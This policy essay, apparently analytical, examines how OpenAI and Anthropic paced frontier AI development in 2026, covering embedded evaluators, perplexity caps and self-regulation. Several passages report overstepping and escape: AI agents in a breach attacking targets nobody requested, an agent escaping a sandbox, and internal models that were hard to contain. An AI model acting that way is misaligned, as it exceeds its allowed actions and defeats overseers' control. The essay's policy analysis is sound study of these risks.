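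But Anthropic could not have been sure of these benefits when it refused, and it kept the limits for months after the designation, when giving way might have ended the dispute. Anthropic had set the limits itself, with no law requiring them, and its leaders kept them under heavy outside pressure. This makes the dispute the best evidence so far that a frontier developer's values can outweigh an immediate commercial interest. It is weaker evidence about the race itself, because Anthropic was restricting what a customer could do and did not have to slow its own research. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day the talks collapsed, so Anthropic's refusal did not leave the military without a supplier. OpenAI said its contract contained similar limits.

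### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its statement of 18 August, says only that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold. Some accounts of the August pause say the company halted a huge training run after rating Astra "Critical". The two-week pause was also separate from the longer hold on the largest planned run, during which staff tested the safeguards on smaller runs.

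OpenAI gave up more than those two weeks. Immediately after the Hugging Face breach, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then examined each kind of work separately before letting it resume. Many Astra experiments were still waiting on 18 August. OpenAI wrote that the changes had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not publish a total figure. Its 20 per cent figure for monitoring is a share of the computing power used to run the monitored models, so monitoring takes a smaller share of the company's total computing power.

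The new monitoring system also shifts the burden of proof, which in an ordinary budget meeting falls on the safety specialist who thinks the work is dangerous. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A researcher who wants to continue must therefore show that the work is safe.

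A written rule contributed to the pause. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the slowdown, and suggested that this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing its own model over cyber risks. But somebody had to decide that the rule applied. In July, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, had told Fortune (2026) that the model behind the Hugging Face breach already seemed to meet the framework's Critical criteria. OpenAI invoked the threshold only in August, for a different model.

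Outside pressure was also growing. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, describes a series of security incidents involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and new efforts in Congress to pass an "AI Kill Switch" bill. OpenAI has said the safeguards were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach, but it also named the breach as one of two developments that had made the work more urgent.

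OpenAI accepted a real cost under its own rule, but it did so after a public failure and with new legislation possible. The pause also gave it time to repair its research systems, which it would have had to do anyway to prevent another breach. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models again in September, after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. It said this pause came "at a real competitive cost", but again gave no figure. A second pause within weeks of Astra's release makes it harder to dismiss the first as merely symbolic.

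### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who assesses an AI developer from within, with access similar to its staff's. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to the idea in September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wanted evaluators to check whether companies follow their safety commitments, to report incidents, and to examine how companies train their models as well as the finished products. Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators*, and OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

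| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six staff of METR, with other evaluators on more limited terms | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's for the METR staff | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports | Evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |

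Anthropic's terms give METR deeper access, while OpenAI's bring in more organisations. How much these differences matter will depend on what each company removes or delays. A company can redact a number that would help a rival, but the public may also be able to learn from that number how fast the company's models are improving. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Calvin suspects that the unredacted version of a METR report on Anthropic contains such figures, though he says he has no inside information.

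Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison is useful but overstates the evaluators' power, because a bank supervisor works for an authority that can fine the bank or restrict its business. METR, a nonprofit, works inside Anthropic at the company's invitation. If a report embarrasses Anthropic, METR has to rely on publicity, and it may worry about not being invited back.

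The companies gave up some secrecy and some control over what the public learns about them, but probably little revenue. The credibility they gained was valuable to Anthropic in the weeks before its listing, and to OpenAI after it had dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom was its contact with METR. Amodei's commitment seems to have come first. A White House accord with AI companies then called for similar steps across the industry, so OpenAI may have been following Anthropic, the government or both. If Anthropic's example did influence OpenAI, this is a small case of the "race to the top" that Anthropic hoped to start in 2023.

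### From warnings to proposals

OpenAI and Anthropic began calling for joint restraint while they were preparing to sell shares. In June 2026, within about two weeks, both companies published warnings about the speed of AI development, released more powerful models and filed confidentially for a stock market listing, as Stan (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*. In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a letter about pacing. Noahpinion reports in *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the letter, but questions whether the letter made clear what pacing means.

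In September Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had become much better at helping to build the next generation of AI, and progress had accelerated since the summer. The second was that the Hugging Face breach had shown that a group of AI agents could attack targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it to study how to control the models.

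His plan had three steps: embedded evaluators at every frontier developer, common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The first was the only step Anthropic promised to take on its own. The plan would slow development but not halt the training of new models.

Altman also called for a slowdown that month, and OpenAI said it would delay its listing, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (Huo, 2026). The delay was the most obvious sacrifice the two chief executives announced that week. Anthropic went ahead with its own listing in November. But a company can also postpone a listing because it expects a low share price or wants to put its accounts in order, so the delay is only modest evidence that OpenAI put safety first.

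In his November essay, Amodei proposed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and pacing of the most advanced models. He also opposed weakening companies' liability for harm or stopping states from going further in most areas. A legal speed limit would restrict Anthropic's own research, so supporting one tests sincerity more than endorsing SB 53 did. Mowshowitz agrees with much of this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), but objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence. He thinks its example encourages rivals both to race and to adopt better safety practices.

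On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies could raise the limits as safety methods improved, but would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the limit.

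### Measuring progress by perplexity

OpenAI's preferred yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a stage called pretraining. Suppose a test text has N tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities p₁ to p_N. Then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N,

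and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. A lower score is better. Engineers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested the measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone. He also published OpenAI's scores, although he acknowledged that they would show competitors where the company stood. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that OpenAI measured them on its internal code. The last two columns below convert the scores, assuming natural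 logarithms.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the correct token (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

So small differences in the score can go with large differences in ability. This makes perplexity useful for tracking progress, but a mistake in choosing the limit would matter a lot.

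Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarises these drawbacks in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

Kaplan first objects that perplexity does not measure anything a model learns after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A perplexity limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

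He also thinks a company could deliberately worsen its score without weakening its model. If a company altered a model to give every correct token nine-tenths of its former probability and moved the remaining tenth to a meaningless symbol, log-perplexity would rise by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, which is more than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The company could then delete the symbol before using the model.

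Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Besides loss, Kaplan would track overall ability after training, ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are more closely tied to the dangers, but they depend on tests whose results are open to interpretation, as Anthropic's staff found when they assessed models under the old Responsible Scaling Policy.

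### Checking, defection and the law

Pachocki's proposal could work only if someone outside the companies could detect cheating. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, recommend auditors who can read the training methods and data and try to elicit abilities a company has hidden. They acknowledge that honest changes in training might be hard to tell from cheating. They also note that scores are difficult to compare when companies divide text into tokens differently, but think a third party could fairly easily build a common test. Embedded evaluators could do much of the auditing if their access covered pretraining and every frontier developer accepted them.

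The companies would also need a response to defectors. Larsen and colleagues warn of an "overhang", progress that companies have discovered but not used. If all developers stopped training stronger models for a year, their researchers might still find methods that triple what a given amount of computing power can achieve. A company that then broke the agreement could apply the whole gain at once, so the reward for defecting would grow as the pause went on. Larsen and colleagues would reduce this temptation by also limiting research on better training methods, but a research idea is much harder to inspect than a training run. They still support Pachocki's proposal, because a temporary delay has value and companies could improve a weak standard over time.

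If the only penalty for breaking an agreement to slow down is that everyone else resumes, a company with a good chance of getting ahead first may break it anyway. Heavy fines or the loss of government contracts would be a stronger deterrent, but only a government can impose them on a company that refuses to cooperate. Foreign companies are even harder to penalize, which is why Amodei wants coordination with China alongside controls on exports to it. OpenAI has not said how its limits would apply to a developer outside the agreement.

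Competition law is another obstacle, because regulators and courts can treat an agreement between rivals to slow product development as an illegal restraint of trade. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. Pachocki's version partly avoids this problem because each developer could adopt a limit individually, but each company would then be free to abandon its limit. A law that set the limit would solve both problems, but the White House accord does not have the force of law.

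### Whom the limits would favour

Slowing all developers equally would lengthen the leader's head start, while capping ability would let rivals catch up. Suppose the leading developer's best model scores 100 on some measure of ability, its rival's scores 80, and each gains 10 points a month, so the rival is two months behind. If a rule halves everyone's speed, the rival is four months behind, because it needs four months to reach the leader's current score. If the rule instead caps ability at 110, the leader reaches the cap in one month and the rival in three, and their models are then equal.

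A company in the lead would tend to prefer a limit on the speed of AI progress, while a company that is behind would tend to prefer a cap on AI ability. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Amodei proposed limiting the rate of progress and OpenAI proposed a cap on ability, so each proposal arguably suited the company that made it.

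But this reading assumes that Anthropic really was ahead, and different metrics give different results for how strong a model is. If OpenAI's unreleased models have the lowest perplexity, a perplexity cap would restrain OpenAI first. Kaplan's objections are also hard to explain by self-interest. A company with thousands of reinforcement learning environments might benefit from a cap that didn't restrict such training, yet he argued that the cap would be incomplete without measures covering it.

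A cap would probably also help companies with many existing customers, since buyers would have less reason to switch if no rival could offer a much better model. The fixed cost of evaluators and audits would also favour large developers, as other fixed compliance costs do. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant this as a merit, and companies are indeed more likely to accept a rule that leaves them no worse off against their rivals. But a company that asks for such a rule also gives up much less than one that slows down alone.

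### Supervised self-regulation

Finance offers one way to combine industry expertise with legal force. US brokerage firms follow the rules of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that can fine or expel its members. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA. According to an essay by Mark on the Effective Altruism Forum, a similar body for AI could require tests before a model is released, such as attacks on the model by outside experts.

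Each developer would have a seat on the body's board, beside independent directors whom the supervising agency approved. Developers could lend safety researchers to the committees that write audit rules. Developers would also fund the body, so it could offer higher salaries than government agencies can. Mark presents this as an answer to the collective action problem, because the same rule would apply to every member.

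Such a body could fill several gaps in OpenAI's proposal by choosing the measure, employing the auditors and punishing defectors. Its rules might also be safer under competition law than a private agreement, because courts have sometimes exempted stock exchange rules that a federal agency supervised. But Congress would have to pass a law making membership compulsory, as it is for most US brokerages. Otherwise, a developer could leave when the rules became expensive.

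The industry could end up controlling its own regulator. Mark answers that AI companies already influence policy through lobbying, and that a formal body would at least make this influence public. That is a fair point, but the comparison with finance is weaker here because FINRA has thousands of member firms, none of which can easily dominate it, while only a handful of companies train frontier models. If five developers each had a seat, the board would need at least six independent directors to outvote them. The members would also supply most of the money and much of the expertise. An agency with its own technical staff and the power to overrule the board could limit these risks, but having to build one would make the model less appealing.

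### Models that stay inside the company

Restricting model releases may not be enough to slow companies down. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and some had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

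OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The Hugging Face breach supports this last point, since the model that broke into Hugging Face's systems was unreleased.

A company that cannot sell a model still has a strong reason to build it, because the model can help with its own research. Suppose an internal model makes research 50 per cent faster. Work that would have taken twelve months then takes eight, and the company can use the four months it gains on a rival to build something it can sell. An internal model can also find faults in the company's products, write its software and impress investors.

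Keeping models internal also removes some of the pressures that favour caution. Customers cannot complain about faults in a model they never use, and outside researchers cannot test it. Many safety rules take effect at release, so they may never apply to a model that stays internal. A limit that applies during training, as Pachocki's would, covers internal models too. Evaluators with access to internal work could also cover them, provided the company does not exclude its strongest models.
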